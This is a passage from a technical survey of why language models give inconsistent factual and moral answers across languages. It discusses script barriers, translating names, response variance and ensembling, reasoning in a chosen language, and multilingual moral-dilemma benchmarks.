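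The 39.9% score overstates the share of facts that transferred, because a model choosing between five options gets some right by luck. If the model guessed the untransferred facts as accurately as the facts it got wrong in English (24.4%), about a fifth of the 258 facts transferred, or roughly 50. Some of its correct English answers were lucky guesses too, so the share may be nearer a quarter among facts it actually knew in English. An easier test, with wrong options drawn at random, inflated the transfer score to 49.9%.

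Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English training text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model did not do noticeably better than guessing. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it got 46% to 51% right. The model trained on the complete Persian text reached 82% on subjects with over a million English mentions, so Persian text about a subject helped greatly even when the subject was common in English.

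Oji and colleagues also report that facts about Persian culture transferred less well than general ones, at 25.0% against 41.5%. The comparison is weak because the model had almost nothing to transfer. It got only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, roughly what guessing would give, and six of those right in Persian.

The removal makes the test harder than most real cases. The model never saw the subject's name in Persian script, so it may not have recognized the person or place. The team tried to rule this out by replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the name. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, but the neutral sentences helped slightly when the test used questions instead of statements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the name or failed to connect it to the fact. It also covers only one small model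 and one pair of languages, which use different scripts.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) proposes a measure that would make such experiments easier to compare. The paper adds invented facts to the training text a controlled number of times in each of two languages. It then estimates how much each mention in the target language, and each mention in the other language, raises accuracy, and derives a score from the ratio. A score of 100% means that a mention in the other language helps as much as one in the target language, and 0% means that it doesn't help. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score is designed not to rise merely because the model gets better at the target language.

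### Which disagreements come from a fact that is not shared

When the source language has plenty of text about a fact and the target language has little or none, a disagreement between them probably arises because the model does not share the fact across the two languages. The middle layers may then contain no answer to the target-language question, in which case no repair to the last layers can recover one. The dubbing of Brad Pitt in German films is a likely example. The model answers correctly in German and wrongly in Hebrew, probably because what it learned about the subject is available only to questions in German.

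A model that answers wrongly in one language may still contain the fact. Ravisankar and colleagues could correct many wrong Italian answers with an English hidden state, so the two languages lacked a shared way to retrieve the content. Mixed-language training and Lu and colleagues' recall vector seem to provide one for some facts, but not all.

Llama 2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, but this is a different case from a missing fact. Chinese text presumably names the capital very often, and "Ottawa" was at least the leading candidate in the model's middle layers.

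Other disagreements arise because a model responds differently to doubtful statements in different languages, rather than from a missing fact or a late error in wording. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, had models judge statements as true or false in eight languages, using only facts whose parts all have names in those languages in Wikidata, a public database. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 80% of the true statements in English and 88% in Korean. When a random subject was swapped in to make the statements false, it still accepted 31% in English and 75% in Korean. The model separated true from false much less well in Korean, which a knowledge barrier could explain, since a name in Wikidata doesn't guarantee that the fact appears in Korean text. But a barrier doesn't explain why the model usually answered "true" in Korean when it couldn't tell. This tendency would produce disagreements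 even about facts that the model had never learned in any language.

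## Names and scripts

When Oji and colleagues removed Persian mentions from their training text, they could not tell whether the model failed to recognize a name in Persian script or recognized it and failed to find the fact. If it doesn't recognize the name, the error occurs before it tries to recall the fact. *Think Before You Link* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model matches words in a text to the things they refer to. Japanese newspapers shorten "the United States" to one character, 米. The model read it as a surname and searched for "Mi surname" instead of the United States, so it could not use what it had learned about the country.

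Languages that share a *script* (a writing system, such as the Latin alphabet) often spell a name the same way, so the model receives much the same tokens. For example, "Brad Pitt" is spelled the same in Spanish and Indonesian. The Hebrew and Japanese spellings produce different tokens, and the model must have learned that they refer to the same man. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) uses the term *script barrier* for the loss of transfer between languages with different scripts, which can affect even related languages.

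### Translating names as a test

*Entity alignment* is the ability to link the names of one thing across languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measured it using the KLAR facts in all 17 languages. They tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each fact has a *subject*, a relation and an *object*. In "the capital of France is Paris", France is the subject and Paris is the object.

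Liu and colleagues tested alignment through translation. For example, a prompt lists three names in Japanese with their English equivalents, then gives a fourth Japanese name for the model to translate. The answer counts as right if it contains the expected name. The alignment score for two languages is the average accuracy in both directions, computed separately for subjects, objects, and facts where the model translates both. They then asked the model the factual questions and measured consistency as the overlap of correct answers for each of the 136 language pairs.

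Pairs with better alignment also had higher consistency. In every model the correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. Liu and colleagues suggest that subjects matter more because the subject is in the question, and a model must identify it before it can recall the fact. That is plausible, but a language with plenty of training text will do well on both tests anyway. Oji and colleagues point out that datasets of this kind also contain questions that need very little recall, such as which country the flag of Sweden belongs to, where the model mainly has to translate the name.

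Consistency was almost always lower than the object-alignment score. To answer consistently, a model has to write the object's name correctly in both languages, a skill that translation also tests. But the translation prompt gives the object in one of the languages, while the factual question requires the model to recall it, so consistent recall is usually harder.

The exception was the smallest OLMo model, with 1 billion parameters, which sometimes scored higher on consistency than on alignment. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its mostly English training data. The scoring method may also contribute. The alignment score divides by all the facts, while the consistency score divides only by the facts that the model gets right in at least one language. OLMo 1B was right in both languages for only 12% of all combinations of fact and language pair, yet its average consistency was 27%. For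 Gemma 12B the figures were 64% and 78%, so the smaller denominator raises the weakest model's score the most proportionally.

Liu and colleagues also classified individual facts, calling a fact aligned between two languages if the model correctly translated its subject or object in at least one direction. In every model, fewer than 10% of the non-aligned facts were consistent, which they take as evidence that alignment is a prerequisite for consistency. Obscure subjects could produce the same pattern, though, since a model is likely to know neither their foreign names nor the facts about them.

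The same counts show that this kind of misalignment can explain only a minority of failures. Gemma 12B aligned more than 99% of facts but was right in both languages on only 64%, so non-aligned facts make up about 1% of its inconsistent cases. The share is at most 9% for Gemma 1B and at most 46% for OLMo 1B. These shares are low partly because a fact counted as aligned if only one translation in four succeeded. Even so, the larger multilingual models can usually translate the names and still fail to answer consistently.

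### Putting the English name in the question

Liu and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One replaces the subject with its English name, so a Japanese question asks about "France" in Latin letters. The other keeps the Japanese name and adds the English one in brackets. The table gives percent accuracy and consistency for five of the 12 models.

| | Accuracy, original prompt | English name instead | Both names | Consistency, original prompt | English name instead | Both names |
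|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 56 | 58 | 51 | 56 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 | 39 | 52 | 55 |

Giving both names worked best in all 12 models, and the gains were largest in languages with non-Latin scripts. Liu and colleagues report the gains as relative percentages, which makes them look bigger than they are. For example, the 43.9% relative gain in consistency for OLMo 13B is 16 points. Giving both names never removed more than about a third of a model's inconsistency, measured as the distance from perfect overlap.

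The gains shrank as models grew in the multilingual families, but in OLMo they rose with size, from 1 point of consistency in the smallest model to 16 in the largest. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a mostly English model depends on English to reach its stored knowledge but has trouble getting there from another language. A larger OLMo presumably also has more English knowledge that the English name can help it retrieve.

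Results with names in other languages support the idea that familiarity with the name matters. Adding the Spanish name helped nearly as much as adding the English one. Adding the Japanese name raised Llama 8B's accuracy only from 71% to 73%, and using the Japanese name alone lowered it to 66%. In OLMo 13B, using the Japanese name alone lowered accuracy from 43% to 27%.

Llama 8B can translate most of the names when asked, which makes it less certain that the English name works by repairing a broken link. The model may have the same difficulty that Chua and colleagues found with whole questions, where being able to translate did not mean that the model used that ability when retrieving a fact. The English name could then be a better cue for facts that the model learned mostly from English text.

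### A shared script and the odds of a right answer

KLAR mostly contains famous facts, for which English is a good cue. Local facts are a harder test, because the model probably learned them in a language other than English. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) used ECLeKTic, whose facts have a Wikipedia article in only one language, and MultiLoKo, which has questions of local interest from 31 languages. The paper tested five *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer: Qwen3 in two sizes, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo 3.1 32B.

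They fitted a *regression*, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. For ECLeKTic the estimated chance of a right answer is

P = c + m + s + 0.999·B + 0.121·K

In this formula, c is a constant, and m and s are adjustments for the model and the source language. B is the model's score, from 0 to 1, on the Belebele reading test in the language of the question. Because Belebele supplies the passage, B measures how well the model understands the language rather than what it knows about the world. K is 1 if the question's language and the source language share a script, and 0 otherwise.

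A shared script therefore adds 12.1 points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Another type of regression, designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave almost the same figures. Bandarkar and colleagues also included terms for whether the two languages belong to the same family and whether they are the same language, and neither was statistically significant. By this estimate, a model that reads Spanish and Indonesian equally well would do about equally well in either language on a question about a Spanish fact.

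Reading ability still explains more of the variation than script does. Most Belebele scores lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so the difference between a model's weak and strong languages can account for far more than 12 points.

The data do not fully support the claim that script matters and language does not. Seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, and the other five each have their own script, apart from the characters that Japanese shares with Chinese. A Hebrew fact can therefore be tested in the same script only by asking about it in Hebrew. MultiLoKo questions appear either in their original language or translated into or out of English, so when the original and translated languages share a script, that script is Latin. Neither dataset can show whether a Russian fact transfers easily to Ukrainian. The regression shows that facts transfer fairly easily among languages in Latin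 script, most of which are European and have plenty of training text.

Indonesian is a useful case because it uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English. Goldman and colleagues, cited by Blum and colleagues, found that it transfers better with English than other Asian languages do.

Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so researchers can change the script without changing the language. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared the features that a sparse autoencoder finds for the same Serbian sentence in each alphabet. The overlap (features active in both versions, divided by those active in at least one) was about 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The paper concludes that meaning matters more than spelling. But about two in five of the features appeared in only one version, even though both versions contain the same words.

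In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) studied stored facts with *knowledge editing*, a set of methods for changing a fact inside a trained model. They found that script similarity was a dominant factor in whether languages shared a representation of a fact, and that consistent answers did not guarantee a shared representation, especially between languages with different scripts.

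### Supplying the original name

Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether names cause the script gap by giving the models the names they might be failing to recover. Google's Gemini 3 Pro picked out the key names in the original version of each question. The team then made each model begin its reasoning with a sentence that stated the name in the source language. In the control, the sentence left out the name. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in percent for the three models reported.

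| | Different scripts, control | Different scripts, name supplied | Same script, control | Same script, name supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

On average, the name added 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. So failure to link names is one cause of the script gap, but 2.1 points is much less than the 12.1 points in the regression.

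The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two figures don't seem to be on the same scale. Bandarkar and colleagues also ran the regression with every factor standardized, which makes the constant equal to the average accuracy, 0.452. The accuracies in the table are much lower, so the scoring or the set-up probably differed. Comparing within the table is safer. There, the average gap between same-script and different-script questions shrinks from 6.5 points to 5.0 when the models have the name, so names account for about a quarter of the gap.

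Part of the rest may come from the other words in the question. If a model learned a fact from Hebrew sentences, the Hebrew name alone may be a weaker cue than a whole Hebrew question. The experiment did not test this guess.

All five models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, although Qwen3 and GLM sometimes reasoned in Chinese about Chinese questions. Reasoning in a common language therefore did not remove the barrier. A model that reads a Hebrew name in Hindi letters and reasons about it in English has to guess a spelling twice. When the question is in the source language, the model already has the original name to use while it reasons. This would explain why supplying the name made so little difference when the scripts matched.

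Some of the script gap may also come from the questions rather than the models. Bandarkar and colleagues caution that rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so translations across scripts may be more ambiguous or wrong. They argue that this affects only the regression, because their other experiments measure a change in accuracy on the same questions. But supplying the original name would help most where the translation garbled it, so part of the 2.1 points may come from fixing bad questions.

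### Training models to doubt a spelling

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach two of the models to work out the original name themselves. They had Gemini write questions along with reasoning about what a translated name might refer to, and the models rewrote this reasoning in their own style. One example pairs a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out with reasoning that identifies it as the video game series *The Legend of Zelda*. Gemini's answers did not need to be correct, because the aim was to teach a way of reasoning, not facts. GPT-OSS-120B trained on 599 such examples and the smaller Qwen3 on 387.

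On MultiLoKo, accuracy on questions that crossed scripts rose from 21.6% to 22.3% in GPT-OSS and from 21.1% to 21.7% in Qwen3. On same-script questions, it rose by only 0.1 points in GPT-OSS and 0.2 in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes have the fact but fail to recall it while reasoning. The gains fit that explanation, but the script gap shrank by only about half a point in each model. The gains were somewhat larger in low-resource languages, though the team notes that answers to individual questions vary more from run to run in those languages.

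## Asking the same question ten times in each language

Variation from one run to the next can produce a cross-lingual gap. If a model's answers vary more in Hebrew than in Hindi, it will get fewer questions right in Hebrew even when its most common answer is the same in both. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that this accounts for most of the cross-lingual gap in current models. On their account, the model has the same answer across languages but gives it less reliably in some, so a knowledge barrier explains little of the gap.

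Piratla and colleagues' main example, taken from a Hindi Wikipedia article, is the question of when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was established. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but often gives a wrong one in Hebrew. Across many runs, its answers in other languages vary widely, but their average is close to 1992. The researchers reason that a model without the fact would guess anything from 1500 BC to 2024, while a model that is merely unsure would give years within about 30 years of 1992.

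That contrast is too sharp. A model that has never seen the founding date can still infer from the name that this is a modern Indian organisation, so its guesses would centre on the late twentieth century. The example fits the noise account but doesn't rule out that the model lacks the fact.

### Biased and unbiased error

To define noise, Piratla and colleagues merge variants such as "order of Santiago" and "ordre de Santiago" so that all languages share one list of possible answers to a question. Each answer *k* has a score *z*ₖ, and the model gives that answer with a probability proportional to e^(α·*z*ₖ). The model nearly always gives its top-scoring answer when the scale α is large, and its answers spread out as α shrinks.

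An error is *unbiased* if the model's answer scores in the target language are a scaled-down version of those in the source language. It is *biased* if the scores differ in some other way and a different answer scores highest. An unbiased error therefore leaves the top answer the same in both languages, whether or not that answer is true.

In the unbiased case, the target-language probabilities are the source-language probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled to add up to 1, where γ is the target scale divided by the source scale. Suppose the model answers 1992 in Hindi 90% of the time, and nine other years share the remaining 10% equally. With γ = 0.5, taking the square root of each probability gives 0.95 for 1992 and 0.105 for each of the other nine. Those nine also total about 0.95, so after rescaling, the model answers 1992 only half the time in the target language.

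Piratla and colleagues then prove how agreement between two languages changes as the model's answers become less random. If the most likely answer differs between the languages, the chance of a match eventually falls to zero, because the model increasingly gives the most likely answer in each language. If the scores differ only in scale, the chance of a match always rises, because the most likely answer is the same in both languages. They conclude that if reducing the randomness brings the answers in two languages closer together, the error was mostly unbiased.

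This test can mislead with only ten answers per language, because agreement can rise between one answer and ten with either kind of error. Suppose a model's English answers are A 40% of the time and B 30%, its Chinese answers are the reverse, and eight other answers share the rest equally. One answer from each language will match about 25% of the time. The most common of ten answers in each language will match roughly 45% of the time, because the eight other answers are rarely the most common. The match rate would fall towards zero only with many more answers.

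### What a confident source answer guarantees

The third result is a lower bound on how often the model gives its favourite answer in the target language:

P(target) ≥ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−γ) · ((1 − P(source)) / P(source))^γ)

Here P is the probability of the favourite answer, which Piratla and colleagues call confidence, and *m* is the number of possible answers. With *m* = 10 and γ = 0.5, the first factor is the square root of 9, or 3. A source confidence of 0.9 makes the second factor the square root of 1/9, or 1/3. Their product is 1, so the guaranteed minimum target confidence is 1/2, as in the Kreeda Bharti example. The example falls exactly at this minimum because its wrong answers are equally likely. If one wrong year had held all the remaining 10%, the target confidence would have been 75%.

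| Source confidence | Guaranteed target confidence, 10 possible answers | 100 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The guarantee is weak unless the model is almost certain in the source language, particularly for questions with a hundred plausible answers, such as a founding date. A model can therefore answer correctly nine times in ten in Hindi but less than a quarter of the time in Hebrew, even though its most likely answer is the same in both languages.

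The bound also predicts that the gap should close as source confidence approaches 1. Piratla and colleagues estimated confidence as the share of ten answers that matched the most common one, and found that agreement between source and target languages rose steadily with it. But a knowledge barrier would produce much the same pattern. The facts a model gives most confidently in the source language are probably the ones that appeared most often in its training data, and Oji and colleagues found that transfer from English to Persian improved with the number of English mentions.

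### Temperature zero

*Temperature* controls how random a model's sampling is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable next token, which removes the randomness. Piratla and colleagues rejected this method because it changed the answers. At the default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the Kreeda Bharti question averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero, it answered 1986 every time. For the year in which Lake Fucino in Italy was declared drained (1878), the answers were 1875 plus or minus 5 at temperature 1, and always 1870 at temperature zero.

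The reason is probably that choosing the most probable token at each step does not lead to the most probable answer. Gemini writes out its reasoning first, and many lines of reasoning can end in the same year. Suppose three lines, each with a 20% probability, lead to 1992, and one with a 40% probability leads to 1986. Always following the most likely path gives 1986, although 60% of the model's runs would end in 1992. Sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer, called *ensembling*, gives 1992.

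This also limits what we can learn from a single deterministic answer per language. A model may give different answers in two languages at temperature zero even if the answer it gives most often when sampled repeatedly is the same in both.

### Combining ten answers

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on ECLeKTic, a dataset of facts that each have a Wikipedia article in only one language, and on about 2,000 questions from Chua and colleagues' mixed-language exam. They asked each question ten times in each language, then combined between one and ten of the answers from each language and compared the source and target results. The difference between the two fell steadily as more answers were combined, for every model on both datasets.

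ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the team used another model to convert each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings of the source-language answers, averaged those from all eleven target languages together, and measured the distance between the two averages. Their baseline was the distance between answers that an automatic judge had marked as correct, which is above zero because the same answer is worded differently in different languages. They counted a question as unbiased if its distance after ten answers fell within the baseline's margin of error. About 90% of questions were unbiased by this test.

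The steady fall in distance is not evidence for either side, because an average of ten embeddings is closer to the model's true average than a single one is, and the distance would shrink even if the languages had different favourites. The level at which the distance settles matters more, but pooling languages can understate their disagreement. If ten target languages share the source language's favourite and Korean has another, pooling all eleven nearly hides the Korean answer. The embeddings also reflect more than meaning. When the team plotted them, the two strongest directions of variation often followed the script, so the published plots use the third and fourth.

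For the exam, the team compared the shares of answers going to each of the four options, and estimated that 95% of questions were unbiased. When the model's most common answer changed between versions, the question added to the remaining 5% only the difference in how often the two versions chose the original answer. For example, if the model chose option B 60% of the time in one version and 40% in the other, and its most common answer changed from B to C, that question added 0.2 to the total rather than 1. If such questions typically added about 0.3, the 5% total would mean that the most common answer changed on one question in six.

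A larger difficulty is that both estimates cover all questions, including the many on which the languages already agreed. On ECLeKTic, the five models were 3.8 to 13.4 points more accurate in the source language than in the target language. Even if 90% of questions are unbiased, the other 10%, where the model favours a different answer in the target language, could account for the whole gap in GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of it in the other two.

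Piratla and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining cases come from faulty questions, and their spot checks found some. In one, the festival name Rock Basement had been translated into Chinese as "Rock Cellar", and the model answered the Chinese question correctly once they restored the name. They also call the datasets carefully vetted, so they evidently don't think such errors are common.

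The questions whose answer is a year, about 18% of ECLeKTic, give a cleaner test because a simple program can check them by exact match. This avoids both the embeddings and the judge, whose error rate was slightly higher outside English. As the team combined more answers, the average years in the source and target languages moved closer together, and target-language accuracy rose. With ten answers, the remaining accuracy gap was not statistically significant in three of four models. But the dataset has only about 70 to 80 distinct questions of this kind, so the margin of error on source-language accuracy is about 6 points either way, as large as many of the gaps.

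A separate study supports the idea that a model has a shared favourite answer across languages. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues compared models on a multiple-choice exam covering 47 subjects in 20 languages. A model's answers in different languages matched each other more often than they matched another model's answers in the same language. Larger and more capable models were more consistent across languages, whereas Lim and colleagues, who compared full rankings of the answer options, had found that larger models were only slightly more consistent.

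### Adding translations to the prompt

The team also tried a form of ensembling that needs only one answer. They put the question in the prompt along with translations into up to five other languages, leaving out the source language's script so that the original question could not appear as a hint. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Source | Target | Gap | Source, five translations | Target, five translations | Gap |
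|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 10.9 | 57.6 | 54.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 8.8 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 39.8 | 41.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 6.0 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 13.4 | 51.4 | 42.9 | 8.5 |

The average gap fell from 8.6 points to 3.3. The share of questions answered correctly in both the source and target languages rose by 3.5 to 5.1 points in the Gemini and GPT models and by 12 points in DeepSeek, a relative gain of about 8% to 50%. Piratla and colleagues call this share the transfer score, and Goldman and colleagues called it overall success. The gains were smaller on MultiLoKo's English questions, between 1 and 6 points.

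These gains are weaker evidence for the noise account than the repeated sampling is, because five translations also give the model several spellings of each name and several wordings, any of which may be a better cue. In DeepSeek, translating the question into English and then answering it raised the transfer score about as much (to 36.2%, against 35.7% with five translations), which suggests that this model had trouble with the question rather than with inconsistent answers.

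The benefit also depended on which language's Wikipedia the fact came from. Five translations helped all five models on facts from English and Chinese Wikipedia. But with two low-resource languages, when facts from Hebrew Wikipedia were asked in Indonesian or the reverse, four of the five models did worse, and GPT-5's score dropped from 46.6% to 31.0%. These subsets are small, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, if the translations only averaged out noise, the direction of the effect should not depend on the source language.

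### What makes the answers scatter

Response variance describes the errors but does not show what causes them. A model's answers could vary in Hebrew because the Hebrew spelling of a name is unfamiliar, the Hebrew question is a poor cue, or later layers convert the answer badly. Any of these would flatten the probabilities, and a vote among ten answers would help with all three.

In their appendix, Piratla and colleagues report that putting the source-language names into the target-language question closed 60% to 70% of the gap on ECLeKTic in Gemini 2.0 models, which suggests that names cause much of it. In Bandarkar and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and a different method, names explained only a quarter of the script gap. Missing text about a name does not seem to explain the effect of names. The name of the Indian hill Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English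 and Korean, yet the model answered a question about it correctly in nearly every language. Across questions, the number of languages in which a name appears on the web was nearly unrelated to the number in which the model answered correctly.

The team has not established the cause, but raises the possibility that a model learns to divide probability among several answers because texts in different languages contradict each other. Doing so may reduce the penalty for wrong predictions during training. The team expects its account to hold only for languages with plenty of training text.

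### Changing the language of the reasoning

If noise were the main problem, many attempts in the language of the question should do about as well as attempts in any other language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (June 2026) allows a direct comparison using six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. It always gave the models instructions for answering in the language of the question. The questions came from ECLeKTic and from CLIKE, whose facts do appear in the language of the question.

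Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy over answering directly by 7 points on CLIKE and 6 on ECLeKTic. Telling the model to consider where the fact probably came from, pick a suitable language, and reason in it raised accuracy by 16 and 15 points with the same amount of compute. Reasoning in English raised it by 12 and 9. For example, when asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires after reasoning in English, but gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, after reasoning in Spanish.

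The paper's detailed results also include thirteen runs per question. The paper combines the answers by majority vote on CLIKE, and on ECLeKTic by a method that can pick an answer that only a few runs gave. Accuracy is in percent.

| | One run | Thirteen runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic, reasoning in the question's language | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| ECLeKTic, reasoning in a language the model picks | 53.1 | 59.3 |
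| CLIKE, reasoning in the question's language | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| CLIKE, reasoning in a language the model picks | 70.4 | 75.0 |

On ECLeKTic, voting over thirteen runs raised accuracy by about 6 points, so noise does lower accuracy there. But changing the language gained 8.7 points with thirteen runs and 8.5 with one. If the change had only reduced noise around an answer the model already favoured, voting should have removed most of that gain. On CLIKE, voting in the question's language did not help. At least one of the thirteen runs was right on 76% of the CLIKE questions, so on about 15% the right answer appeared but lost the vote. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses. In the other cases, the answer the model favoured in that language was wrong.

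These figures can be reconciled with those of Piratla and colleagues. A lasting difference of about 9 points between the combined answers means that the model's most likely answer differs between languages on at least roughly 9% of the questions, close to the 10% that Piratla and colleagues estimate are biased. The most likely answer is probably the same across languages on most questions. The remaining questions are enough to produce much of the gap, and more sampling will not remove that part of it.

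Part of the gain on ECLeKTic comes from the instruction to consider the fact's origin. When the models were told only to choose a language and translate, accuracy was about 50%, no better than with thirteen runs in the question's language. Accuracy was also higher with the instruction than when the prompt named the true source language (51.0%). Working out where Stiglitz came from may lead the model to recall other facts about him that the word "Spanish" alone would not prompt.

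The same paper measured consistency after allowing for accuracy. It sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right, and calculated how often the direct answers agreed in each group. Those rates, applied to the more accurate method, predict how much consistency should rise from accuracy alone. With one run in a language the model chose, 70.8% of the pairs agreed, compared with 49.8% for direct answers and a predicted 66.4%. The extra 4 points are real but not surprising, because if the Italian and Japanese versions of a question both go through Spanish, they will tend to end in the same mistake. That agreement comes from the shared route and doesn't show that the Italian and Japanese versions had the same answer to begin with.

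### Comparing whole distributions of answers

When a question has several right answers, comparing only the most common answer in each language misses much of the variation. Manev (July 2026) therefore compared the full spread of ten answers per question in each language, at each of two temperatures and with the wording varied at random. On his scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean.

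Manev concludes that the differences are systematic and not sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both temperatures, but this doesn't rule out noise, since small samples differ by chance at any temperature. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% would show an average difference of about 0.16 between two sets of ten answers in the same language. A model that chose evenly among five answers would show nearly 0.4, about the figure he reports for people's occupations. Questions that always get the same answer would show no difference, so the right baseline depends on how much the answers vary. Manev could have measured it by comparing two sets of English answers.

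For each target language, his test set had about 25 subjects on which the English and target-language answers differed in some way. Only about 8 of these subjects had no answer in common between the two languages, and those are hard to explain as noise around a shared favourite. On the others, the two languages gave overlapping sets of answers in different proportions, which could be noise, a real change of preference, or both.

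On subjects where Gemma 3's English and German answers differed, Manev's persona prompt, which told the model to answer as a typical German, reduced the average distance between them from 0.52 to 0.40. He also reduced the distance to 0.44 by adding a vector to the hidden states, built from the difference between runs ending in the answer preferred in German and runs ending in the one preferred in English. If the languages differed only in how strongly the model prefers the same answer, changing which answer it prefers should not reduce the distance, though noise in the original English sample could account for part of the reduction.

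The vector was fragile. Manev tested it at all 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best layer ranged from 24 to 47 depending on the language and how he had built the vector. It also changed answers about facts that needed no correction. In one Bulgarian setting, it moved the English answers for 182 ordinary subjects further from the desired answers and moved only 36 closer. The persona prompt hardly affected answers about such facts.

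Manev also wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per country about everyday customs, all in English. One is about the usual time for dinner and offers an earlier time typical of English-speaking countries and a later one typical of Spain. Without the persona or the vector, the model chose the option typical of the target country about a third of the time. The persona raised that to 86%, while the vector barely changed it. The model evidently had the Spanish answer and gave it when the prompt placed the diner in Spain. Neither dinner time is wrong, and more samples would not show which one the model should give.

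## Moral dilemmas in six languages

Researchers can study moral dilemmas without deciding which answer is correct, by asking speakers of each language to judge a dilemma and checking whether a model gives their answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its revised version covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and includes models from 2026.

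The study tests 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model read a dilemma and reasoned about it in the same language, then gave a *verdict*, such as whether an action was permissible. The reasons it wrote are its *rationale*.

The dilemmas come from four datasets. MoralExceptQA, which has 148 stories about breaking a rule, and ETHICS, a much larger collection of cases on topics such as duty, justice and character, were originally in English. The third, CMoralEval, is Chinese, and the study uses 6,072 of its items. The translation program SeamlessM4T translated these three datasets into the other five languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas per language, with verdicts from annotators who speak that language.

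### Scores against each community's own verdicts

Farid and colleagues score the verdicts with *weighted F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with what share of that label's cases it finds. The weighted score averages these results, giving common labels more weight. Guessing between two options scores about 0.5.

UniMoral is the most direct test because each language has its own answer key. The table gives the 13 models' average, lowest and highest scores on it.

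| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Lowest | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor labels of English origin can be the main reason models do best in English, since UniMoral should be free of both.

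The highest scores are fairly similar in all six languages, though, while the lowest vary much more. English was the top-scoring language for only five of the 13 models and tied for first in a sixth. It has the highest average because no model did badly in it, while several scored very low in Arabic or Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.90 in Arabic and 0.79 in Hindi, both above its 0.77 in English. Gemma 4 26B is newer and larger and officially supports Arabic and Hindi, but it scored 0.13 in each.

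A score of 0.13 is so far below guessing that poor moral knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A model could get it by nearly always choosing the less common option, or by failing to give a verdict in the required format. In one example from Farid and colleagues, the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. Eleven of the 13 models scored below 0.5 in Hindi. Without a count of unreadable replies in each language, the Hindi average shows that most of these models do the task badly in Hindi, but not that their moral judgments differ from those of Hindi speakers.

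### Matching a community and agreeing across languages

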